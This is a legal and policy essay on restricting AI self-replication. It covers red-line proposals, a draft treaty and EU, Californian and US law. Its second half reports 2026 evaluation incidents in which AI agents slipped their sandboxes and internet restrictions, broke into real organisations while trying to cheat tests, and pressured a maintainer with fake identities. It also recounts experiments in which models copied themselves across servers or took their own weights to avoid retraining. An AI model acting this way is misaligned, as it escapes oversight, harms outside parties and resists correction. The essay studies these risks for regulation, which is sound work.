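In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists met in Beijing for the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) and agreed on several "red lines", or limits AI should never cross. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) includes the red line that AI must never be "able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance". The signatories, who included the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, meant this to cover both exact copies and new systems of similar or greater ability.

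The meaning of "able" is unclear here. A model on a sealed network might know how to copy itself but have no way to do it. The research organisation FAR.AI, in *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, reads the Beijing statement as a call to prohibit developing systems that can replicate autonomously. The World Economic Forum (2025), which mentions the statement as a similar idea, lists "unauthorized self-replication" among the things AI systems must not do. A developer whose model could copy itself but never did would break the rule as FAR.AI describes it and comply with the Forum's.

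The scientists also asked for human "approval and assistance". Taken literally, this would stop the owner of an AI system from letting it copy itself unless a person helped.

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, launched during the UN General Assembly in September 2025 and signed by more than 300 prominent people, asks governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026. One example on its website is a ban on developing or deploying AI systems "capable of replicating or significantly improving themselves without explicit human authorization". This rule is about ability, and it drops the requirement for assistance. The organisers endorse no specific red line and leave the definitions to scientists and diplomats, so the signatories have not agreed to this wording.

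*A Narrow Path*, a 2024 plan by the campaign group ControlAI, aims to prevent anyone from developing superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) for 20 years. One of its conditions is that no AI should be capable of breaking out of its environment. Breaking out overlaps with self-replication, but either can happen without the other. A model could attack outside computers by sending them commands, without ever moving its weights. It could also copy itself without breaking out, if its operator had given it access to a second machine.

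None of these red lines mentions anyone's state of mind. Their drafters expected governments to turn them into law, and said more about enforcement than about guilt. The Beijing signatories wanted governments to register the most powerful models, and countries with inadequate rules to lose access to global markets. They put the burden on developers to show that their systems would not cross the lines. The *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, from a later IDAIS meeting in Venice, repeated this requirement. The Global Call proposes licences, compulsory audits and severe penalties under national law, with an international body to check compliance.

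Governments have been more cautious. Ministers at the AI Seoul Summit in 2024 did not prohibit anything, but according to *Breaking the Wall of AI Self-Replication*, they recognised that severe risks could come from "autonomous replication and adaptation conducted without explicit human approval or permission".

### A treaty that limits training

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains the most detailed proposal, a draft treaty. Scher, Abecassis and their colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence. The draft mainly restricts the training of new models and research that could make them more powerful, and it has no separate rule on self-replication.

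Countries that joined would ban any training run of more than 10^24 arithmetic operations. Runs of between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and smaller ones would need none. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, take about a week to perform 10^22 operations and would take about two years to perform 10^24.

Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. Developers can work out in advance how many operations a training run will use, so the draft treaty limits that instead. The limit is also meant to prevent anyone from creating superintelligence by accident. Scher and colleagues contrast their draft with a treaty on blinding laser weapons, which does not try to stop anyone from making one by accident.

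Article II of the proposed treaty therefore provides that anyone who develops AI beyond the limits without authorisation "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". A company that exceeded the limit to build a better translation program could not defend itself by pointing to that purpose. The assumption matters because Article XII lets countries act against projects aimed at superintelligence, if necessary by sabotage or military force. They are supposed to try sanctions and diplomacy first, except in emergencies, and to use no more force than necessary. The treaty's council would review each action, but the review might come only after the action had been carried out.

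Each country would set penalties strong enough to deter individuals from doing banned research. Scher and colleagues also suggest that countries might extend crimes against humanity to cover researchers who deliberately try to build superintelligence at humanity's expense. Unlike the assumption in Article II, that charge would depend on what the researcher actually intended.

The treaty would do little about copying by models that already exist. Scher and colleagues estimate that developers had used more than 10^24 operations on each of 50 to 100 models by mid-2025, and they accept that countries cannot stop people from using the ones with public weights. Training OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, for example, took about five times the proposed limit, but OpenAI designed it to run on a single powerful chip. The treaty would require monitoring only for groups of chips with more computing power than 16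 H100s, so a copy of such a model on a small private machine would break none of its limits.

### Penalties already in law

The European Union's AI Act penalizes poor risk management, not replication itself. Its preamble mentions models "making copies of themselves" as a risk. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must assess and reduce serious risks, and a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how. Its signatories must always assess four risks, including loss of control. Each signatory sets its own criteria for acceptable risk and promises not to proceed with a model that fails them.

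Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine these developers up to 3 percent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, if they break the rules "intentionally or negligently". A company that never wanted its model to copy itself could still be fined for not properly assessing whether it might, even if the model never escaped.

An escape can itself count as a serious cybersecurity breach under official guidelines on incident reporting. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* explains that the guidelines give "(self-)exfiltration of model parameters", roughly the copying of weights out of a secure environment, as an example.

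California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model evades its developer's control. A company that does not follow its own plan can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. In Congress, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill in September 2025 that would fine companies at least $1 million a day for deploying an advanced system without taking part in government testing. Both measures address loss of control in general rather than self-replication specifically.

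| Proposal or law | Who must comply | What it forbids | State of mind | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDAIS, Beijing | Developers, through national laws | Systems able to copy themselves without approval and assistance | None stated | Loss of market access |
| Global Call's example | Developers, through national laws | Developing and deploying systems able to replicate without authorisation | None stated | Left to each country |
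| *A Narrow Path* | Developers, through national laws | AI able to break out of its environment | None in the condition itself | None in the condition itself |
| Scher and colleagues' treaty | Countries, and everyone under their control | Training above 10^24 operations, and listed research | Aim of superintelligence assumed | National penalties, sanctions, force as a last resort |
| EU AI Act | Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models | Failing to assess and reduce serious risks | Intention or negligence | Fine of up to 3 percent of turnover or €15 million |
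| California's act | Largest developers | Failing to publish or follow a safety plan | None for breaking the plan | Up to $1 million per violation |

### Why campaigners do not want to wait for harm

Fast Company's *The time for AI self-regulation is over* (2025) says the Global Call aims for proof in advance that systems will not cross the lines, "rather than relying solely on liability after harm occurs". Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, one of the Call's lead organisers, fears that a handful of companies could cross dangerous thresholds before any law is in place, and that remedies would then come too late.

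Copying adds another reason to act early. According to the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*, an earlier group of scientists recommended that an AI system which crossed a red line should be shut down at once, "including all copies". Nobody can shut down copies they cannot find. If a model has spread to strangers' computers, each owner has to remove it separately, as the owners of machines infected by the Morris worm had to. Penalties and compensation would not make the copies easier to find.

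The campaigners also argue that common rules would stop companies from moving to countries with weaker ones. They point to the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons as evidence that rivals can agree when disaster would hurt them all. Compliance with those treaties is easier to check, because inspectors can look for factories and stockpiles, while a copied file takes up no visible space. Segerie suggests a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency that could inspect AI companies. Inspections would help with the companies' own models but much less with copies that had already left them.

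Segerie has conceded that the systems he was writing about could replicate in principle but not at full scale on the internet. He was more worried that self-improvement was close. This is a reason to agree on rules early, but it also means the danger from copying depends partly on abilities that a ban on copying would not cover.

### Banning the act, the outcome or the ability

A legislature could punish people who deliberately cause an AI to copy itself onto computers without the owners' permission. It could punish the developer whenever a model replicates without approval, even if the developer didn't intend it. Or it could forbid anyone to develop or deploy a model that is able to replicate without approval.

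| Person | Ban on the act | Ban on the outcome | Ban on the ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A criminal who tells an AI to spread | Guilty | Not guilty, unless the law also covers users | Guilty if running the model counts as deploying it |
| A developer whose model copies itself although nobody asked | Not guilty | Guilty, but only after the copying | Guilty before the copying |
| A developer whose model could copy itself but never does | Not guilty | Not guilty | Guilty |
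| A researcher who makes a model copy itself on the laboratory's own computers | Not guilty | Not guilty, because the researcher approved it | Guilty without an exemption |

The ban on the act is the easiest to justify, and existing law on computer damage already covers much of it. A criminal who sends an AI into other people's computers intends at least the break-in. But the ban would not apply to a developer who never wanted the model to spread and might be as surprised as Morris was.

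A law that punishes the outcome does apply to that developer. Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* proposes something similar in civil law. It would classify creating and operating highly general, capable and autonomous AI as an "abnormally dangerous" activity, which would make the people responsible strictly liable for the harm. This would give victims a better chance of compensation, but it would do little to deter a developer who thinks an escape almost impossible.

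The ban on the ability to self-replicate applies before anything has escaped. It also applies to developers whose models would never have copied themselves, which is a drawback if the ability comes with useful skills. A model that can install software and manage servers has most of the skills it needs to install a copy of itself.

### When does the developer choose?

A ban on developing models that can copy themselves has the same problem as a ban on the outcome, but at an earlier stage. A developer chooses the training data, the method and the amount of computing, but does not directly choose what the finished model can do. If nobody can predict that beforehand, as Scher and colleagues argue, a company may not know that its model can copy itself until it tests the model. Punishing the company for developing the model would then mean punishing it for a result it did not choose and perhaps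 did not expect.

Deployment is a better point at which to apply the law, because the model already exists and the developer can test it. But an offence of deploying a model known to be able to replicate would give companies a reason not to test. The Beijing signatories' burden of proof deals with this. If the offence were deploying a model without adequate evidence that it cannot replicate, a company that had not done the tests would be guilty whatever they would have shown. The offence would also have to cover internal use and experiments, since a model might copy itself before its release.

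Tests are also better at finding an ability than at predicting behaviour. Suppose a model succeeds in 30 percent of its attempts to copy itself, but makes an unprompted attempt in only one session out of 100,000. If testers ask it to copy itself ten times, they have a 97 percent chance of seeing at least one success. If they instead watch 1,000 ordinary sessions, they have a 99 percent chance of seeing no attempt, and a company that relied on those sessions could truthfully report that it had seen none. Over a million customer sessions, the model would still make about ten attempts and three copies.

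Legislators would still have to decide what counts as successful self-replication. In an easy test, the testers might put the weights in an open folder, give the model a password for a second computer and ask it to install itself there. In a hard test, the model might have to get its weights out of a protected system, pay for a computer and keep running while people tried to remove it. A law based on the easy test could ban many ordinary programming assistants, while one based on the hard test might allow a model that was missing only one step, which a later model or a criminal could supply.

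A permitted success rate would cause trouble too. If the limit were 5 percent, a model at that limit would have a 99.4 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent tries. Morris made a similar mistake when he programmed his worm to copy itself one time in seven onto computers that reported already having it.

The result also depends on where the model runs. A company can keep its weights on a protected machine, so that even a model with the skill to copy them cannot reach them. If the law counted that as compliance, it would in effect impose a duty of containment, which a company could carry out deliberately and an inspector could check. Companies that publish their weights cannot contain them this way, because a model could download its own weights like anyone else. Under a strict ban on the ability to self-replicate, publishing a capable model would probably be illegal,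 even if the publisher had trained it to refuse to copy itself and a customer had removed that training.

### Ordinary copying

Critics can fairly object that copying is a normal part of computing. Companies back up their models, run many copies of the same model at once, and start more when demand rises, often automatically. AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with some independence, may start other agents to share the work. If the new agent is a copy of the same model, the first has arguably replicated itself, even though the copy runs on the company's own computers and the company can switch it off.

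The proposals try to exclude this with the words "approval" and "authorization", but do not explain whether one approval can cover many copies. If each copy needs its own approval, a service that starts 10,000 copies a day would need 83 hours of checking a day at 30 seconds per copy, and an employee given that job would soon approve copies without looking. But if one general permission is enough, a customer who clicks "allow" on a list of terms might have authorised uncontrolled copying.

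A workable rule could let people approve copying in advance, with limits on how many copies are made, which computers they use and how long they run. The limit on copies would have to apply to the total, unlike Stuxnet's limit, which applied to each USB drive. It would also help to define replication by whose computers the copies occupy. A company could then start as many copies as it liked on machines it owned or rented, but even one copy on a stranger's machine would break the law.

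Defining a copy is harder. *How to Count AIs*, from the Institute for Law & AI, notes that AI systems can copy, split and merge, and that what looks like one agent often consists of several instances of different models. A model might train a smaller one to imitate it, or alter its own weights slightly before moving them. The Beijing signatories covered these cases by including new systems of "similar or greater abilities", but a court would then need a way to compare abilities. An inexact definition may do less harm in a rule about entering strangers' computers, because the intrusion is wrong whether or not the new system is a true copy.

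### The cost to research

A strict ban on developing models able to replicate would outlaw the research needed to enforce it. Testers have to ask models to copy themselves, and they need capable models to develop better tests. The Beijing signatories also called for more testing and better methods. The law would therefore need an exemption for contained experiments, perhaps with graded precautions like those laboratories take with modified microorganisms. Scher and colleagues would let the treaty's technical body authorise training for safety evaluations, even above the usual limit.

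Their other restrictions would affect many more researchers. Their draft forbids research that would greatly improve general-purpose models or reduce the computing needed to train them. It also forbids funding, teaching or publishing such research. They estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, while the main AI conferences attract about 70,000 people. They concede that restricting research is "controversial and normally a bad idea", and encourage work on particular applications such as medical diagnosis.

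The proposal includes a ban on research because, without it, the limit on training would soon stop very little. It uses an estimate that the computing needed to train a model of a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 operations to train today would take about 1.2 × 10^22 after four years. A few months later it would take fewer than 10^22, the level below which nobody needs permission.

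A law that banned only copying onto strangers' computers would not need to restrict research as much, because better training methods would not make the offence harder to define. Researchers could keep improving models and studying replication on their own machines. But the models would also become better at copying themselves, and each developer would have to repeat the tests for every new model.

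## Do AI developers stand where worm authors stood?

In July 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, each discovered that AI agents in their hacking tests had targeted real organisations without being told to. Like Morris, all three had deliberately started software that did something they had not planned. Unlike him, they could switch it off, and they published reports on what had gone wrong.

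### What each organisation chose

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could exploit software flaws. It had switched off some of the safeguards in its customers' versions to see what the models could do without them. It meant the agents to work separately and without internet access, but they got round both restrictions. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they then broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, while looking for ways to cheat on the test. Between 11 and 13 July they obtained credentials, some private data and four private code repositories.

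METR, which evaluates AI models, sent two staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI for a total of six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through a channel they were not supposed to have, and that about 700 joined the attack. These numbers are approximate because the investigators had to leave much of the analysis to AI systems that were often unreliable.

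OpenAI had also set some tasks that probably had no solution. The test had 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved, and OpenAI found that those 198 included 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed with each other. The company had trained the model behind most of the attack to be persistent.

After OpenAI disclosed the attack on 21 July, Anthropic reviewed its records of 141,006 test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that six of the runs led to break-ins at three organisations, the earliest in April. Anthropic had told its Claude models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, an outside testing company, had left a connection open. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 broke into the same organisation and reached a database containing several hundred rows of real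 data. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public registry. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, one of which belonged to a security company that scans such packages. The model then used that company's credentials to get further into its systems.

AISI, by contrast, deliberately gave its agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters, to find out what the models could do in a real attacker's position. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of one hacking challenge with several models. In ten runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Nine of those ten runs used Mythos 5, about a fifth of the 43 runs with that model. In the worst case, an agent created fake identities and used them to press the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code.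 The maintainer refused, and AISI found no real-world harm.

| Organisation | What it chose | What it did not choose |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Hacking tests with reduced safeguards, and a restart after agents had compromised one of its own systems | Internet access, messages between separate agents, the attack on Hugging Face |
| Anthropic | Hacking tests without the usual filters, and instructions that set no limits on where to search | Internet access, the three break-ins |
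| AISI | Open internet access, no filters, no live monitoring designed for the test | Attempts to deceive real people and plant malicious code |

Other developers have had similar trouble. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026) lists cases from Irregular's tests of Google's Gemini and Meta's Muse Spark, among others.

### Did any of the agents copy themselves?

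None of the three organisations reported AI self-replication. Anthropic states that Claude did not "exfiltrate itself" in any of its cases. AISI reports that its agents did not try to break out of the isolated machines it had given them. OpenAI's account of the intrusion lists stolen credentials, data and code, but no copied model. The agents attacked other people's computers remotely.

Mythos 5's package came closest to behaving like a worm, because it ran on computers that nobody had selected. But it did not copy itself from one computer to another, because each of the 15 systems had downloaded it from the registry. Once the registry's security systems removed it, no other systems could download it.

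OpenAI could stop its agents because they ran on its own computers. It began halting the tests on 19 July and by 23 July reported that it had shut down all work involving that family of models. On 29 July it found another version still in use and shut it down. A company that can overlook a model on its own computers for six days is unlikely to find every copy on other people's.

### How well can models copy themselves?

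RepliBench, AISI's main test of self-replication, divides the ability into four parts: obtaining money and computers, getting hold of the model's weights, installing them on another machine, and staying there. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the 2025 results, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50 percent on 15 of 20 groups of tasks. This score counts a task as passed if the model succeeds at least once in ten attempts, so a model with a 7 percent chance on each attempt would have about an even chance of passing.

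AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that the success rate on its self-replication tests rose from 5 percent in 2023 to 60 percent in 2025. The leading models in late 2025 were best at obtaining money and computing power, and struggled to install themselves elsewhere and keep their access. AISI warns that even a perfect score would not show that a model could copy itself in practice or would try to. The tests also score the four parts of self-replication separately, and a model with a 60 percent chance of completing each part would complete all four in only about 13 percent of attempts.

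Air and colleagues at Palisade Research instructed AI agents to break into a specific server, which the researchers had made vulnerable, and set up a working copy of a model there. The Qwen models, whose weights are public, copied themselves. The Claude and GPT models could not reach their own weights, so they installed the larger Qwen model instead. The Claude and GPT results therefore measure the skills needed for self-replication, not self-replication itself.

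| Model | Released | What it copied | Attempts, excluding refusals | Working copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | No date given | Itself | 47 | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | No date given | Itself | 48 | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | Qwen3.5-122B | 36 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | Qwen3.5-122B | 36 | 81% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Qwen3.5-122B | 47 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | Qwen3.5-122B | 36 | 33% |

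In a further experiment, the researchers gave Qwen3.6-27B a single prompt on a machine in Canada. The model copied itself to a server in the United States, that copy set up another in Finland, and the Finnish copy set up one in India. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes, after which the researchers stopped it.

Each of these servers had one simple weakness and no defences, and the researchers gave the agents the address of the next target. The servers also had the specialised chips needed to run the model, which few machines on the internet have. Air and colleagues think finding suitable servers would probably be the main obstacle outside a laboratory.

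The results also suggest that such a population of copies would have died out. It can grow only if each copy makes more than one new copy on average. The success rate of Qwen3.5-122B fell from 19 percent at the first server to 9 percent at the second stage and 6 percent at the third. At 6 percent, each copy would need more than 16 suitable targets to replace itself. The model also refused the task in 78 percent of third-stage runs, and if those count as failures, each copy would need about 70 targets. Successful replications took between 30 and 60 minutes, far slower than Slammer but close to Code Red's doubling time of 37 minutes.

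*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) calls the evidence on autonomous replication "speculative" and conflicting, based on two studies from 2025. RepliBench suggested that models fell short of replicating autonomously, while Pan and colleagues found that a model could copy itself when they gave it direct access to the second machine. According to the review, neither study showed a model replicating over a sustained period while also acquiring resources and evading detection. Air and colleagues have since shown a model breaking into the second machine, but most of the gaps the review identified remain.

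### Would a model try it without being told?

Air and colleagues also describe studies of whether models attempt to copy themselves. Zhang and colleagues found in 2025 that more than half of the models they tested tried to do so under operational pressure when they had control of a group of computers. Greenblatt and colleagues trained Claude 3 Opus on documents indicating that Anthropic would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. In a controlled experiment, the model then took its own weights in 35 to 80 percent of trials, compared with 0.5 percent without that training. But AISI had seen no spontaneous attempts in its own tests by the end of 2025.

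Most of these experiments gave the model a reason to copy itself. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes another such experiment, in which an agent must keep a service running while an automatic process repeatedly shuts parts of it down, so copying itself is a sensible way to do the job. It is harder here than in Morris's case to identify a person who chose the copying. The developer did not ask for a copy, the customer asked only for a reliable service, and neither had considered that the model might copy itself.

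Controlling the weights may not prevent every kind of replication. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) explores models that write the program and training material used to build a new model. Most of the work uses models with 10,000 to 1.2 million parameters, the numbers that make up the weights. The larger Qwen model has about 122 billion, so the work is still a long way from a useful system rebuilding itself.

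### What the developers could have foreseen

Morris's expectations are mostly a matter of inference from his code. AI developers leave a much better record, in alerts, transcripts and published policies. OpenAI's includes these steps:

- In late May an internal team saw an agent using the improvised message channel and gaining internet access that it was not supposed to have.
- On 27 June security staff traced suspicious activity to the hacking test and advised that there was no need to stop it.
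- On 5 July they found that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal system. They made repairs, and the tests resumed on 7 July.
- On 8 July agents were on the internet again, and three days later they were inside Hugging Face.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed some of these signs and failed to act on others. OpenAI accepts that some of the signs could have led to an earlier response. It adds that the leaders who handled the July alert did not know about the message channel or understand its importance.

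Whether a company knew something depends on whose knowledge counts. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), the federal appeals court for the First Circuit ruled that a bank knew whatever its employees collectively knew, even if no single employee knew all of it. On that view, OpenAI knew by 5 July that its agents could reach the internet, cooperate and take over a system. Other American courts have been wary of combining employees' knowledge in this way to prove intent. English courts have traditionally looked for the guilty state of mind in the few people who direct a company, though Parliament has begun to widen this to senior managers. The traditional rule makes it harder to convict a company whose leaders are slow to learn of problems.

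Even if OpenAI's knowledge were counted as a whole, its lawyers could answer as Morris's did. OpenAI had made repairs and may have believed the repairs had dealt with the danger. This answer is weaker for OpenAI because it had already seen the problem happen, while Morris had only imagined his.

AISI's report comes close to describing a conscious risk. AISI had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier models, and admits that it did not revisit this judgement quickly enough as the models improved. Its agents took unsanctioned actions between 25 and 28 July, after OpenAI had announced the Hugging Face attack. AISI did not expect conduct this severe, but it is hard to see how the next tester could claim the same. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler told businesses in *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents* that "the risk is no longer hypothetical".

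Company policies may also be evidence that developers foresaw self-replication. According to Air and colleagues, Anthropic's safety policy once treated autonomous replication as an ability that would require stronger safeguards. The 2024 version made it only a checkpoint, and the 2026 version drops it from the thresholds for those safeguards. OpenAI moved it to a category for further research, so it no longer delays releases. A company that has written such policies cannot claim that it never considered self-replication. But if courts used these documents as evidence of recklessness, companies would have an incentive to write vaguer ones. Laws such as California's, which require the largest developers to publish their plans, reduce that incentive but don't eliminate it.

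### Why the existing crimes do not fit

American computer crime law requires a deliberate act against someone else's computer, so proof of foresight would not be enough to convict OpenAI, Anthropic or AISI. Their staff deliberately started programs that attack computers, but they aimed them at test systems they were entitled to attack. If WannaCry escaped from a test, its authors were in a similar position, except that they had a criminal plan.

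The British offence has the same gap, because it requires the person to know that the act is unauthorised. A criminal who tells an agent to attack a hospital knows this, but a tester who tells it to attack a simulated hospital does not, even if the agent attacks a real one.

No criminal charges over the three sets of incidents appear to have become public by early October 2026. Axios' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* reports that Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry in September. An official of the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection and competition regulator, confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that the agency was investigating several AI companies. That investigation reportedly began before OpenAI disclosed the attack, so the attack apparently did not prompt it.

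### Harm by systems without intentions

In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents without Intentions* (2024), the Yale law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argue that if liability depends on intention, using an AI program could give people immunity for harm they would have to answer for if they caused it themselves. They propose objective standards that would hold the people and companies behind the program responsible. The law could treat the program as intending the reasonably foreseeable consequences of what it does, or require the people who design and use it to take reasonable care. In some cases it could hold them strictly liable.

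The summer's incidents suggest that requiring reasonable care would work better than attributing intentions to models. One OpenAI agent generated "This is arguably unauthorized" while considering the attack on Hugging Face. A person who wrote that and carried on would be in serious trouble. Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing its package would be wrong on the real internet, then wrongly concluded that it was in a simulation. A person who honestly made that mistake might have a defence. Anthropic's internal research model broke into a company and stopped once it had evidence that the target was real. If the law treated such text as a state of mind, Anthropic's guilt would vary from one model to the next, although its mistake was the same each time. Developers would also have a reason to train models not to produce these records, which investigators relied on heavily.

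Attributing intentions in criminal law raises another objection. Ayres and Balkin drew much of their argument from civil matters such as defamation, where the aim is to compensate a victim and reduce risk. The public understands a conviction for intentional damage to mean that someone meant to do harm. If the only evidence is that the harm was foreseeable, the company's fault was negligence, and the offence should be one of negligence.

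The Law Commission of England and Wales, which advises the government on law reform, published *AI and the law* in July 2025. It warned of "liability gaps", in which an AI system causes harm and no person is legally responsible. A court may struggle to decide what a developer knew about a risk, or whether the developer caused the result, because it is often unclear how a system reached its output. The paper made no proposals for reform, but it discussed giving some AI systems legal personality, so that they could be sued or prosecuted, and recognised how radical that would be. This would be a weak remedy against an escaped copy, because a court could not fine a copy it could not find, and the copy might own nothing.

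Causation is probably the easier of the two problems. In English law, a free and informed decision by another person usually breaks the link between a defendant's act and the harm. An AI system is not a person, so its behaviour need not break the link. For strict liability offences, even a stranger's act does not always break it. In a 1998 case, the company Empress Car had kept a diesel tank with an unlocked tap in a yard that drained into a river, and an unknown person opened the tap. The House of Lords upheld the company's conviction for causing pollution because such interference was an ordinary fact of life. After the summer of 2026, a prosecutor could argue that it is also ordinary for an agent to look for forbidden ways to complete a task.

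In its 2021 *Report on Criminal Liability, Robotics and AI Systems*, the Singapore Academy of Law saw little difficulty in applying existing offences to people who use a system to do harm on purpose. For harm that nobody intended, it examined legal personality for the system, new offences concerning risky computer programs, and duties modelled on workplace safety law. Under the safety model, a company commits an offence if it fails to take reasonably practicable precautions.

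British safety law shows how this can work for something that spreads. In 1993 the Court of Appeal upheld the Science Museum's conviction for exposing the public to a risk of legionnaires' disease from badly maintained cooling towers. Prosecutors did not have to show that the bacteria had escaped or that anyone had fallen ill. A similar offence for AI tests could have applied to an unnoticed internet connection in April, before any model used it. Liability would depend on what the company did about containment, so nobody would have to decide what the model intended. The offence could also cover a contractor such as Irregular, which matters when two companies each thought the other had closed the connection.

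### Is a company easier to deter?

A worm's author may escape punishment by staying anonymous, but a large AI developer has offices, a bank account and customers. An investigator who finds one of its models on a stolen server would know whom to ask. Companies also have lawyers who read the rules, so ignorance of the law, which weakens the felony-murder rule as a deterrent, should matter less.

In the earlier model, a worm author who put the chance of a runaway at 1 percent released the worm for a benefit of 10. If the chance of punishment rose from 20 to 90 percent, the expected penalty would be 0.9 × (20 + 0.01 × 500) = 22.5, and the author would hold back. But 18 of that comes from the penalty for the release itself. Running a powerful model is lawful, so a developer faces no such penalty. Its expected penalty is 0.9 × 0.01 × 500 = 4.5, so it goes ahead unless it puts the chance of a runaway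 above about 2.2 percent. Being easy to find therefore makes a developer easier to deter only if the law penalises something the developer knows it is doing, or if the developer thinks a runaway is likely enough.

Repeated testing should give a developer a better estimate of the risk. Morris released one worm and had no record to learn from, but Anthropic knows that six of 141,006 runs ended in a break-in, about one in 23,500. If the next 100,000 runs carried the same independent risk, the chance of at least one more break-in would be about 99 percent. The runs were not independent, because a few faulty set-ups caused all six break-ins, and Anthropic has since changed its procedures. The calculation still shows why a company that runs this many tests cannot ignore a very small risk per run.

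A company with assets can be made to pay damages, but only up to the value of what it owns. Steven Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) showed that people who cannot pay for all the harm they might cause have too little reason to take care. Suppose a company with $50 billion in assets has a 1 percent chance of an escape that would do $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, but the company can lose at most $50 billion, so its expected loss is only $0.5 billion. It would refuse to spend $1 billion on a precaution that removed the risk. A company with $200 billion in assets would expect to lose $2 billion and would pay for the precaution.

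Fines can also be too small to matter. California's maximum of $1 million per violation is only two and a half times the roughly $400,000 in computing credits that METR used to investigate the Hugging Face attack. Shareholders bear the cost of a fine, while an employee who restarts a test too early may lose nothing. American law sometimes punishes the people in charge. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket company's president, who was fined $250 over rats in a warehouse because he had the authority to prevent the problem and had not done so. Prison terms on the same basis would be much harder to justify, for the reasons that make Morris's possible sentence troubling.

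*Corporate Crime Deterrence* (2014), a review by the criminologist Sally Simpson and colleagues, found little clear evidence that punitive laws alone prevent corporate offences. Combining measures such as inspections and penalties seemed to work better. Prosecution makes even less sense for AISI, since fining a government body would only move public money around.

The prospect of punishment might also stop companies from looking for incidents. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic managed to contact had noticed the break-in. Suppose a breach carries a penalty of 500 and outsiders have a 2 percent chance of tracing it to the developer. A developer that never checks its records expects a penalty of 10, while one that checks and reports its findings pays 500. METR says that while drafting its report, it worried that harsh treatment might discourage other developers from inviting outside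 investigators. A duty to keep and review test records, with a separate penalty for neglecting it, would do more to encourage checking than a larger fine for the breach.

Companies face some consequences even without a penalty. OpenAI locked away the model behind most of the attack, stopped training models derived from it and delayed other training. Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on the day it found the first suspicious transcripts. Both companies therefore had their own reasons to prevent a repeat, though they would have had the same reasons before July if they had thought the danger likely.

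### Copies that outlast the penalty

The organisations could end the 2026 attacks by stopping their own agents. Any working copies on other people's computers would have kept running, since each copy in Air and colleagues' experiments ran on its own once it had the model's weights.

A worm's author can sometimes help to stop it, as WannaCry's authors could have by registering a domain name. An AI developer may be able to do less to stop copies of its model. It could describe the model and perhaps help other companies recognise it, but the copies need not obey the developer. They could also become hard to recognise if they altered themselves or ran on different kinds of machine.

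After a model escapes, a fine large enough to bankrupt its developer might do harm by scattering the engineers who know the model best when governments need their help to find its copies. Courts could reduce this problem by letting the company keep operating under supervision, or by requiring developers to pay into a clean-up fund before they run a model that could escape. Advance payment would also influence a developer that thought escape impossible, because the amount would not depend on its own estimate of the risk.
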